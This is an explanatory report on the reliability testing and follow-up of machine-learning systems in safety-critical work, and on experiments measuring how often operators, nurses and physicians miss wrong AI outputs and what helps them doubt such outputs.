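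Real data on accidents and equipment faults are often scarce, so developers may train a system partly on data generated by another AI system. If they do this repeatedly, the results can converge until they are useless, a related problem that researchers call model collapse. Markussen and colleagues add that artificial data can also help if developers design them to match the statistical properties of real data.

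### How much testing can show

Testing before release cannot remove the need for follow-up, and some simple arithmetic shows why. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p once this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

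To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need about 46,000. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 trials in total to reach 95% confidence.

Engineers have long used this kind of test for mechanical and electrical equipment, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to systems that sort inputs into two classes. Developers of learned systems often have to allow for some failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of stop-sign recognition software that has to miss fewer than 149 of the 100,000 stop-sign pictures in a test.

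The trials also have to be representative, meaning that each case must be as likely to appear in the test as in real operation (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). The stop-sign test uses pictures from public streets in Germany, so passing it is weak evidence that a system will work on streets elsewhere.

Suppose the train's obstacle detector has passed 30,000 trials without a failure, 900 of them in fog. The railway can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for that mix of weather. For fog alone, the 900 trials support a limit of only 3/900, or 1 in 300. If the train moves to a line where fog is constant, the limit the railway can claim becomes more than 30 times weaker, even though the detector has not failed or changed.

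The number of trials can also overstate the evidence when the trials are not independent. Suppose the 30,000 pictures come from 300 journeys, 100 from each. If the detector tends to get all the pictures from one journey right or all of them wrong, the evidence is closer to that from 300 trials, and the limit is about 1 in 100. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a theorem for checking how much doubts about independence weaken a claim.

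The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing for conventional software and recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. At one output an hour, 30,000 trials take nearly three and a half years. Nuclear process control needs a failure rate of one in a million, and the 3 million trials needed to demonstrate it would take more than 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had already concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that nobody can confirm such extreme figures for complex software.

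For conventional safety software, a company can rely on the written rules and the strict process that produced them, as well as on tests. Wiesbrock argues that only statistics can settle how well a learned system does its job. The developers of a learned system therefore have less evidence besides the tests to rely on when operation stops resembling the test.

### Frozen models and models that change

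Learned models add to the work of follow-up whether they stay fixed or change after entering service. A frozen model keeps the same parameters. If its outputs are repeatable, the same input gives the same output five years later, but wear or new conditions may have made that output wrong. Developers may retrain other models at intervals, or those models may keep learning from each new measurement.

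| Model | What can change | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Equipment, process conditions and working practices | Compare inputs with the training data and outputs with later measurements; review the model when sensors, equipment or procedures change |
| Retrained at intervals | The same, and the model at each release | Also check the new training data, test each version on old and new cases, and keep the previous version ready |
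| Keeps learning | The same, and the model at any time | Automate these checks, screen each measurement before the model learns from it, and have a way to stop the learning |

Retraining also weakens the evidence from operation, because a new version has no operating record of its own. A model that gives one output an hour and gets new parameters every two weeks produces 336 outputs per version. Even if all of them are right, they show only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.9%. Developers can run each version through thousands of stored test cases, but those cases go out of date as conditions change.

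Hotvedt and colleagues tested how much updating improves flow models, using 26,743 measurements taken over more than five years from ten wells on the Norwegian field Edvard Grieg. They trained six types of model on data from before 2019 and compared the predictions with later measurements. With an update every six months, the estimates were off by 13.7% on average across all wells and models. Updating every two weeks reduced this to 10.8%, and learning from every new measurement reduced it to 3.7%.

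Some of that improvement may have little to do with the models. A benchmark that repeated the last measured flow beat nearly all the models that were updated every two weeks or every six months. A company that measures the flow every day can track a slowly changing well with little help from a model. Models trained only on well tests, many of them weeks or months apart, had much larger average errors, and frequent updating hardly reduced them. The average error was 25.7% with updates every six months and 22.4% with learning from every test.

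A statistical test on nine wells found a shift in the inputs after about two weeks in two of them, but only after about five months in two others. For one well with little sign of drift, learning from every measurement raised the simplest model's error from 9.4% to 12.5%. A single update schedule may therefore be too slow for some wells and make the model less accurate for others.

Markussen and colleagues suggest continuous learning as one way to counteract deterioration. The flow meter results support this where measurements are frequent, but continuous learning replaces some follow-up with other follow-up. According to Hotvedt and colleagues, the company needs fast screening for faulty sensor readings, because the model learns from each reading as it arrives. It also needs software to monitor drift and forgetting, because people cannot keep up by hand.

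Vatn and Myklebust (2026) observe in *Human factors in the age of AI* that developers of rule-based systems could test with users until the system was ready for deployment. With machine learning, it is far harder to tell when that point has been reached, so Vatn and Myklebust think AI experts have to keep working with users and domain specialists for as long as the system is in service.

### Does AI need separate treatment?

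Markussen and colleagues themselves qualify the claim. In discussing how companies keep bad outputs from causing accidents, they write that AI may aggravate the familiar problems of software but in many cases "will not fundamentally change the situation". For example, an automatic shutdown with its own sensors stops the process whether the cause is a programming mistake or a drifting model.

A learned system can still need more follow-up, because the shutdown protects the crew but does not make the model more accurate. Drift affects safety if the shutdown sometimes fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations a year, an error rate of 1% led to one accident a century. If drift raises the error rate to 5% and everything else stays the same, that becomes one accident every 20 years.

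Bye argues that the requirements for checking how developers built a system, and for validating the final product, should be the same whatever technology the system uses. He also thinks engineers can treat some machine-learning components much like deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. He excludes large language models because they can invent answers.

One of his examples is a machine-learning controller that regulated the level in a tank at a chemical plant, where engineers could not use a classic controller. According to a presentation at an NRC conference in 2024, it worked perfectly once trained. A controller with such a narrow task is easy to confine in the way Bye recommends.

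Bye is right that repeatability avoids one of the problems above, since engineers can rerun a test and expect the same result. But it does not prevent errors from drift. A frozen flow model gives the same answer before and after sand has worn the valve, even though the correct answer has changed.

One system can also need more work than another to meet the same requirement. Suppose a company has to keep failures below 1 in 10,000 outputs for ten years. It may be able to rely largely on the evidence it gathered at the start if it uses a fixed program in a stable plant, but it has to keep gathering evidence if it uses a model whose inputs drift. Bye's principle therefore allows more follow-up where a system needs it, but does not justify requiring more just because a supplier calls a product AI.

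The flow meters provide the best evidence for the critics. One of the six models was a set of physical equations with a few adjustable constants, such as the density of the oil. Its average error fell from 18.1% when it was updated every six months to 4.2% when it learned from every measurement. The neural network's error fell from 12.4% to 3.2%. The physical model needed updating just as much because engineers had fitted its constants to data too. But the written equations did help when data were scarce. When the models had only occasional well tests to learn from and were updated every six months, the physical model's error was 21.8%, compared with 40.7% for the neural network.

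How much follow-up a system needs therefore depends more on how much of its behaviour comes from data and how fast its surroundings change than on whether it counts as AI. A frozen, repeatable component such as the tank controller needs little more follow-up than conventional software, provided that its inputs stay within the tested range and a level sensor soon reveals any mistake. The difference is also small if the alternative is a physical model that engineers have to recalibrate anyway.

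An obstacle detector that has to cope with new lines and weather needs much more follow-up than conventional software, as does any model that changes in service. The difference is even larger when the correct answer becomes known late or never, as when crews replace a pump before it can fail. An adviser based on a large language model also needs repeated trials of the same question. The drilling adviser needs a lot of follow-up even if its developers freeze it, because every new well can take it into rock that its training data did not cover.

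## Experiments on whether people notice wrong AI outputs

An analyst who doesn't know whether to enter a miss rate of 10% or 40% can consult experiments. In most of them, researchers give people a task and an automated aid that is usually right. At some point they make the aid give a wrong answer while evidence against that answer is available, and they count how many people follow the aid.

These questions predate language models. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh wrote about complacency, in which operators monitor an automated process too little because they assume it is working. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick suggested in 1999 that people who follow wrong advice may not have looked for other evidence, or may have found it and discounted it. Counting errors can't show which of these happened, so Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch also recorded what people looked at (*Human Performance Consequences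 of Automated Decision Aids*, 2012).

### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated space capsule

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system controlled the cabin air automatically until a fault occurred, such as a valve leaking or sticking open. The student then had to work out the cause from tank levels, flow readings and graphs, and send the right repair order. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

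Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had a program that named the cause of each fault. For a third of them it only gave this diagnosis, for another third it also listed what to do, and for the rest it carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. All the students had passed a test on the possible faults. The researchers told the 42 that the program was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before acting on it.

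The program diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours and then got the nineteenth wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, a miss rate of 43%. Among the 14 students without the program, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of those who missed the error could probably have diagnosed the fault on their own.

The researchers had expected more misses with more automation but didn't find them. The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis, 7 of the 14 who also received a list of actions, and 5 of the 14 whose program did the repair. With groups this small, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. In normal operation, the students whose program did the repair confirmed diagnoses after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups. They also skipped more of the checks on the most complex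 faults, where checking meant trying out a control action as well as reading a display.

On average, the program still clearly helped. Students without it got about 91% of their diagnoses right during the same period, and students with it got almost all of them right when the program was right. If students missed 43% of the program's errors, it would raise the overall share of correct diagnoses unless more than about one in five of its own diagnoses were wrong. A company could install such an aid, see fewer mistakes, and have no reason to suspect that its operators miss nearly half of the aid's errors. The average also gives every mistake equal weight, although an aid may go wrong mainly in the unusual situations where a mistake does the most damage.

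### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who missed the error, only 7 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to expose the error, and those readings unambiguously contradicted the program.

The computer also recorded how long each student spent on each reading. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual, apparently because something didn't fit. Students who missed it spent as long as they had when the program was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

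To find out, they ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly report what was on the screen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the program and accepted its diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 couldn't recall all the readings they had checked.

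The two experiments agree, although the finding depends on a handful of people, and someone who can't remember a number might still have noticed it at the time. In terms of signal detection theory, these students had little sensitivity to the error, rather than too high a threshold for doubt, because they never took in the evidence. Telling them to be more suspicious would have helped only if it made them read more carefully.

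A record of which screens an operator opened is also weak evidence that the operator checked the AI's output. Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong advice had opened everything they needed to check it. On a rig, a driller could glance at the return flow and misread it as the normal value that the AI system had led them to expect.

### After the first failure

The second experiment also tested how people respond when they have already seen the aid fail. All the students used the version that carried out the repair. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

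Of the 44 students who had never seen the program fail, 9 followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with only 2 of the 44 who had. The introduction to the program was the same as in the first experiment and warned that the program could be wrong, so experiencing one failure made students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than the warning alone did.

The early failure also sharply lowered the students' trust ratings, and it took roughly 20 correct diagnoses for them to recover. Their checking stayed thorough even as their trust returned. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed throughout the session, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. A company that asked its operators how much they trusted a system would therefore learn little about how well they were checking it.

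Students did not miss the error more often after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 missed it after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. The difference is too small to draw a conclusion from, but it does not support the idea that people become steadily less careful as a system keeps giving correct answers. However, 20 correct diagnoses in one session is far fewer than an operator sees in a year.

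### From miss rates to risk reduction

These results can go straight into the accident calculation, where a miss rate of 10% corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 10.

| Situation | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Miss rate, with 95% confidence interval | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 43% (29% to 58%) | 2.3 |
| First failure, second experiment | 9 of 44 | 20% (11% to 35%) | 4.9 |
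| Second failure, second experiment | 2 of 44 | 4.5% (1% to 15%) | 22 |

Only the students who had already seen the program fail did better than the one-in-ten chance of failure that the standards allow analysts to assume, and even their interval extends to 15%. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues with essentially the same task, in which 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one case and 75% in another. These are factors of 4.8 and 1.3.

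In the earlier drilling example, a miss rate of 10% led to one accident a century. At 43%, the company would have one accident every 23 years, and at 4.5%, one every 220 years. The differences between the rows therefore matter at least as much as any single figure.

Each student faced only one final error, so the experiments show what share of people missed it but not how often the same person would miss such errors. Every student may have had a 43% chance of missing it, or 43% of them may miss almost any error while the rest miss almost none. The average accident rate is the same either way, but in the second case the rate on a given shift would depend heavily on who was working, and a company could lower the average by finding out who needs more practice.

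The conversion also assumes that an operator who notices an error can still deal with it. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers took the program away. Students who had made the repairs themselves kept the oxygen level within its limits better than before they had the program. Students whose program had made the repairs did slightly worse than before. The effect was weak, but it appeared after only two hours.

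### Pilots and plant operators

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in a study described by Manzey and colleagues, gave pilots aids that were sometimes wrong about ice on their aircraft. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. When the aids were right, the pilots made more correct decisions than they did without help. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than without help. This was mainly because they often followed the advice despite independent evidence against it from the physical feel of the aircraft.

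Wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the problem. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in military-style command decisions, where accuracy fell most when the aid named a single best option. In the capsule experiment, however, the amount of automation made no clear difference to misses. An earlier capsule study by Lorenz and colleagues found that people checked more when the program would act by itself unless they vetoed it, but that program gave them a fixed period in which to object, so they lost nothing by checking during it. It is therefore unclear whether operators would be more alert if an AI system presented a diagnosis instead of a recommendation.

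Control rooms are closer to the driller's cabin, but most control-room experiments study something other than whether people notice wrong AI outputs. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 had AI decision support, along with filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. The participants had to handle a pressure control failure, a nitrogen supply failure, and a reactor at risk of overheating during a flood of alarms.

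*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people with and without AI support in a simulation of the same kind of plant. The support improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers warn that it could weaken situation awareness and lead to over-reliance.

In both experiments, the researchers introduced faults in the plant but not in the AI system's advice, so an operator who always followed the advice would have appeared to perform excellently. The results can show whether good advice helps an operator under pressure, but not how often operators miss wrong advice.

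Amazu and colleagues also want to predict whether an operator will handle an alarm successfully, using records that the control system already keeps, such as reaction times and the screens the operator opens. These records can reveal a skipped check, but the capsule results suggest that an operator who opens the right screens without taking in the information will look diligent unless the analysis also considers how long they spent reading.

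### Nurses and misleading predictions

In the largest recent experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged 10 historical cases of patients in intensive care. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published it in npj Digital Medicine and explained it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Participants saw vital signs, laboratory results and other data, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good participant gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

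Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency care, notes marking the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A decline of more than 100% means that participants are more worried about safe patients than about emergency patients. Suppose that participants without AI rate their worry 4 points higher for emergency patients than for other patients, on average. An improvement of 60% widens this gap to 6.4 points. A decline of 100% closes it, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. After a decline of 120%, participants rate their worry 0.8 points higher for the safe patients.

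These figures can't be converted into a miss rate, because nobody had to accept or reject anything. A hospital would first have to decide at what level of concern a nurse should call a doctor. Researchers could then count the emergencies in which a misleading prediction prevented the call.

The experiment is more informative about whether a person and an AI system can make up for each other's errors. Participants working alone easily handled some routine cases that the algorithm got wrong, but they made mistakes on the same cases once they could see its misleading prediction. They therefore did not compensate for the algorithm's errors in the way Radpour hopes people will in the laboratory. According to Morey, Rayo and Woods, follow-up analyses suggest that participants had come to think about the patient differently, rather than becoming lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

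The notes, which drew attention to the relevant data, did little to counter a wrong prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else.

The order in which people see information may also matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

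An average would hide most of the difference between predictions that help and predictions that mislead. If nine predictions in ten improved judgement by 60% and the tenth worsened it by 108% (both figures are the midpoints of their ranges), participants would still do 43% better overall. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore want organisations to test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, does poorly and fails, and to report the results for each kind of case separately.

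### Physicians with ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly divided them into two equal groups and gave them 75 minutes to work through six written cases. Both groups could use ordinary medical references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while for the other the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

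Other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

Half of the recommendations in the second group were sound, so this average probably understates the effect of a wrong one. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have scored only about 62% on the three flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not have been misled by recommendations they never opened, so the effect on those who did read them was presumably even larger.

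The trial's registration, as given by MedPath, awards 18 points for the best first-choice diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one. The two groups' scores of 90.5% and 76.1% are therefore not the shares of diagnoses that were correct, since the same score can come from a few wrong diagnoses or from many reasonable alternatives. Neither this score nor the trial's other scores measure the share of errors that physicians caught.

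The comparison group also makes the result harder to interpret, because it received good advice on the three cases where the other group received flawed advice. A physician who recognized a wrong recommendation but couldn't solve the case alone would also have scored lower. The trial therefore shows the difference between good and bad advice, but not whether physicians did worse with bad advice than with none. The capsule experiment could show this because some students worked without the program.

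Another objection, from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, is that the result may show the effect of wrong information in general and have nothing to do with automation. Physicians might also do worse if a colleague or a textbook misled them, and the trial did not compare automated advice with advice from other sources.

To decide this, the researchers would need another group that receives identical wrong recommendations but believes they come from a human specialist. If both groups did equally badly, the cause would be wrong advice, whatever its source. If the group that knew its advice came from ChatGPT did worse, this would be evidence of automation bias. A group with no advice would also show how hard the cases were.

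The objection is sound, and it also applies to the experiments with the students in the capsule, the pilots and the nurses. Those experiments compared performance with the aid to performance without it, but not to performance with a human adviser who was wrong in the same way. The results of all these experiments might therefore reflect an ordinary human tendency to start from whatever answer is offered.

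The accident calculation is the same whether people are misled by AI in particular or by any confident wrong answer. A driller who accepts a wrong pressure estimate from an AI has missed the error, even if the driller would also have believed a geologist. The distinction matters more for how the company responds. If the problem is specific to AI, teaching operators about its weaknesses may help. If any confident wrong answer has the same effect, replacing the AI adviser with a human one would not improve detection, and a colleague on shore who sees the recommendation before checking it may also be misled.

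The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because both groups had it. Trained physicians who were free to ignore the advice still did clearly worse when some of it was wrong.

### Would operators at work do better or worse?

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in the drilling example, where 1% of outputs are wrong. The capsule program was wrong in one of 19 diagnoses, and the altered ChatGPT recommendations were wrong half the time. People who keep seeing errors have good reason to be suspicious, so operators could miss a larger share of errors in service than participants did in the experiments. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model rarely makes mistakes. Harvard D3 describes a related hypothesis by the researcher Dell'Acqua that the better an AI system is, the less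 reason people have to make an effort themselves.

Researchers have a practical reason for using so many errors, since experiments with rare errors take much longer. To show with 95% confidence that people miss fewer than 10% of errors when only 1% of outputs are wrong, they would need about 30 wrong outputs without a single miss, which requires about 3,000 outputs in total. At the rate in the capsule, where a fault came up roughly every seven minutes, the experiment would take more than 330 hours of participants' time. It would take ten times as long for a system that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs.

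The sessions were also short. Manzey and colleagues point out that habits of reliance develop over months or years at work, while their experiments had to reproduce them within hours. A student on the second day of a study has not worked many quiet night shifts or lost skills through months of disuse. This too suggests that the measured miss rates are too low.

Students may be worse or better than working drillers at noticing wrong outputs. An experienced driller knows how a healthy well behaves and may sense a problem long before a student would. But the students in the first capsule experiment had learned every possible fault the day before, whereas a driller may last have practised for a kick months ago. The results for pilots and physicians suggest that professional knowledge offers limited protection against wrong outputs. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither years of experience nor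 familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, although their experiment included only 12 licensed nurses.

Markussen and colleagues hope that operators who understand the process well will catch errors. The capsule students understood the process, as the 13 correct diagnoses without the program show, but many still missed the error. Knowledge of the process may well be necessary for catching errors, but it wasn't enough for these students. Most of them seem to have gained what they lacked from one experience of failure.

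The effect of workload is harder to judge because none of these experiments gave people the same wrong advice under light and heavy workloads. They therefore can't show how a flood of alarms would affect the miss rate. The capsule program made the work feel easier, most of all for students whose program did the repairs, but this group did not catch significantly more errors than the others. They may have put the attention they saved into the side tasks, since they remembered the carbon dioxide readings better from the moment they received the program. Students did check less completely when checking took more effort, making nearly 98% of the necessary checks on the simplest faults and 91% on the most complex ones.

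The evidence available in the experiments also differs from that in real work. In the capsule, the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. The early signs of a kick can be much fainter, so errors on a rig may be harder to catch. The physicians, by contrast, had fewer chances to discover a mistake than they would in a clinic, where they could examine the patient, ask another question or wait to see whether a treatment worked.

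Finally, nobody in the experiments could get hurt. The capsule students received €70 for completing the study, whether or not they caught the error, and people may well try harder when lives depend on it. But the students also had explicit instructions to check every diagnosis, and rejecting a correct one had little consequence beyond lost time. On a rig, a driller who stops the pumps unnecessarily has to explain the delay to the company and may hesitate to do it again.

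## Experiments on what helps an operator doubt and override

Students in the capsule simulator missed fewer errors after they had seen the program fail, so a company may be able to lower its operators' miss rate. An operator needs several things to catch a wrong output in time: a sign that it may be wrong, evidence to check it against, enough time, and the authority and means to act. Providing these can also make operators reject more correct outputs, so a fair test has to count those rejections as well as missed errors.

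### Using a confidence figure

Many AI systems can attach a confidence to each output. An operator can trust this figure only if it is well calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Developers check this by grouping past outputs by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If only 70% of the outputs with 90% confidence were right, the system is overconfident, and developers can use the same records to lower its figures.

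A well-calibrated confidence figure may still not help an operator find errors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pressure estimates are wrong, and that the screen shows 99% confidence for all 1,000. The calibration is perfect, but the driller can't tell which ten to doubt. Now suppose that the screen shows 99.9% for 900 estimates, one of which is wrong, and 91% for the other 100, nine of which are wrong. The calibration is still good, and the driller can find nine of the ten errors by checking 100 estimates. But a driller who rejected all 100 without checking would reject 91 correct estimates.

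Engineers can also show a range instead of a percentage. Conformal prediction calculates ranges that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. Suppose later measurements showed how far off the model was in 99 past estimates, all for wells it did not learn from. The engineers take the 90th smallest error, say 12 bar. If the next estimate is 500 bar, the screen shows 488 to 512 bar.

The new estimate brings the number of errors to 100. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and the true pressure then lies within the range. With n past cases and an accepted failure rate α, engineers take the error in place

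k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This works even with a poor model, although the ranges will be wide. For a system that chooses between labels, the same method produces a prediction set, which is a list that contains the correct label at the chosen rate. A list of one label suggests an easy case, and a list of five is a reason for doubt.

The 90% is an average over all cases. If one layer in ten is a rare kind of rock, the ranges could contain the true pressure 95% of the time in common rock and only 45% in the rare kind, and the average would still be 90%. Engineers can calculate separate ranges for each kind of rock if they have enough past cases of each, but they have none for rock that nobody has drilled.

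### Inputs unlike the training data

Calibration and conformal prediction both assume that new cases resemble old ones. When they don't, the stated confidence can be badly wrong, and it may even rise. A network that sorts inputs into two classes typically calculates a score z for one of them and converts it into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 2 gives 88% confidence, a score of 4 gives 98%, and a score of 8 gives 99.97%. In a network built from straight-line pieces, like the flow model described earlier, the score can keep growing as the input becomes less like the training data, which pushes the confidence toward 100%.

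Developers can therefore check the input separately. One method measures how far a new input lies from the nearest training examples and flags it if it is farther away than 99% of ordinary inputs. This can catch unusual combinations of values that a range check would let through. Another method trains several models on the same data and flags an input when their answers differ, because models that agree on familiar inputs often disagree on unfamiliar ones.

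A limit of 99% still flags about 10 in 1,000 ordinary inputs, which is the same as the drilling adviser's error rate. Some errors also come from inputs that look familiar, as in the earlier cases of the faulty sensor and the sand-worn equipment.

Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the experiment with nurses, begin their preliminary list of design principles with this problem. According to Ohio State University's summary, a machine should show people where it does not fit the real situation, even if it cannot detect the mismatch itself. For the driller, a designer could display the depths and rock types in the training data beside those of the current well.

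### Errors without a flag

Flagging some outputs can make an operator less careful about the rest. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Without flags, the operator catches 60% of the errors. Engineers then add a check that flags 7 of them. The operator now catches 80% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the others, having started to assume that unflagged recommendations are correct.

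| | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a flag | 7 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Without a flag | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Total | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The check flags 70% of the errors, yet the number of missed errors falls only from 4.0 to 3.8. It would have fallen to 2.6 if the operator had continued to catch 60% of the unflagged errors. If the operator caught fewer than about 13% of the unflagged errors, they would miss more errors with the flags than without them.

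False flags can also lead an operator to reject correct recommendations. If the check also flags 5% of the 990 correct recommendations, the operator sees about 57 flags, only 7 of which are on errors. An operator who rejects one in five of the wrongly flagged recommendations rejects about 10 correct ones, while catching 0.2 more errors.

### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested flags of this kind on 72 physicians. These physicians had at least 10 hours of training in language models, according to the registry entry on FindATrial, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. Qazi also led the earlier trial in which physicians saw planted errors in ChatGPT's output.

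Qazi and colleagues had physicians work through six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

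This is direct evidence that warnings about specific outputs can help trained professionals, but the overall score combines cases with good and bad advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with bad advice, the physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. They may instead have gained more than that on those three and lost a little on the others by doubting good advice.

That possibility matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. Suppose the ratings raised scores by 18.2 points on flawed cases and lowered them by 3 points on sound ones, which would also give an average gain of 7.6 points. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, these effects would lower the average score by 2.8 points. A hospital might still want the ratings if a missed error does far more harm than a false doubt, but it would need to know both effects before deciding.

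The trial also tested two measures together, so it can't show which one worked. The benchmark figure may have changed how much the physicians trusted ChatGPT in general, but only the rating could flag a particular wrong recommendation. The rating is less useful the more often the three other models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, and they may share some because developers train many language models on similar text. On a rig, three models that use data from the same faulty pressure sensor would probably all give a wrong estimate a green light.

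### Explanations that persuade

Two studies give little evidence that explanations help operators check an AI's output. In the experiment with nurses, notes marking the relevant data hardly changed people's judgements. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When explanations were added, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

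Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. In one of its two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI system gave the right answer for 10 of the 12.

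Some participants saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their answers without AI.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
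|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of explanation that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have raised people's threshold for doubting the AI without making them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants who saw a prediction and a confidence figure but no explanation still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong.

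Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The explanation therefore improves average accuracy as long as the AI is wrong less than about 42% of the time. But if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false doubt, as in the earlier example, the explanation does more good than harm only if fewer than about 0.7% of predictions are wrong. At error rates between these two thresholds, a developer who reported only average accuracy would recommend an explanation that does more harm than good.

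In one of the study's examples, the AI system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V explained this wrong prediction by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. A lay person could recognise little in this misleading explanation as false. GPT-4V is an old model, so the size of the effect may differ with current models.

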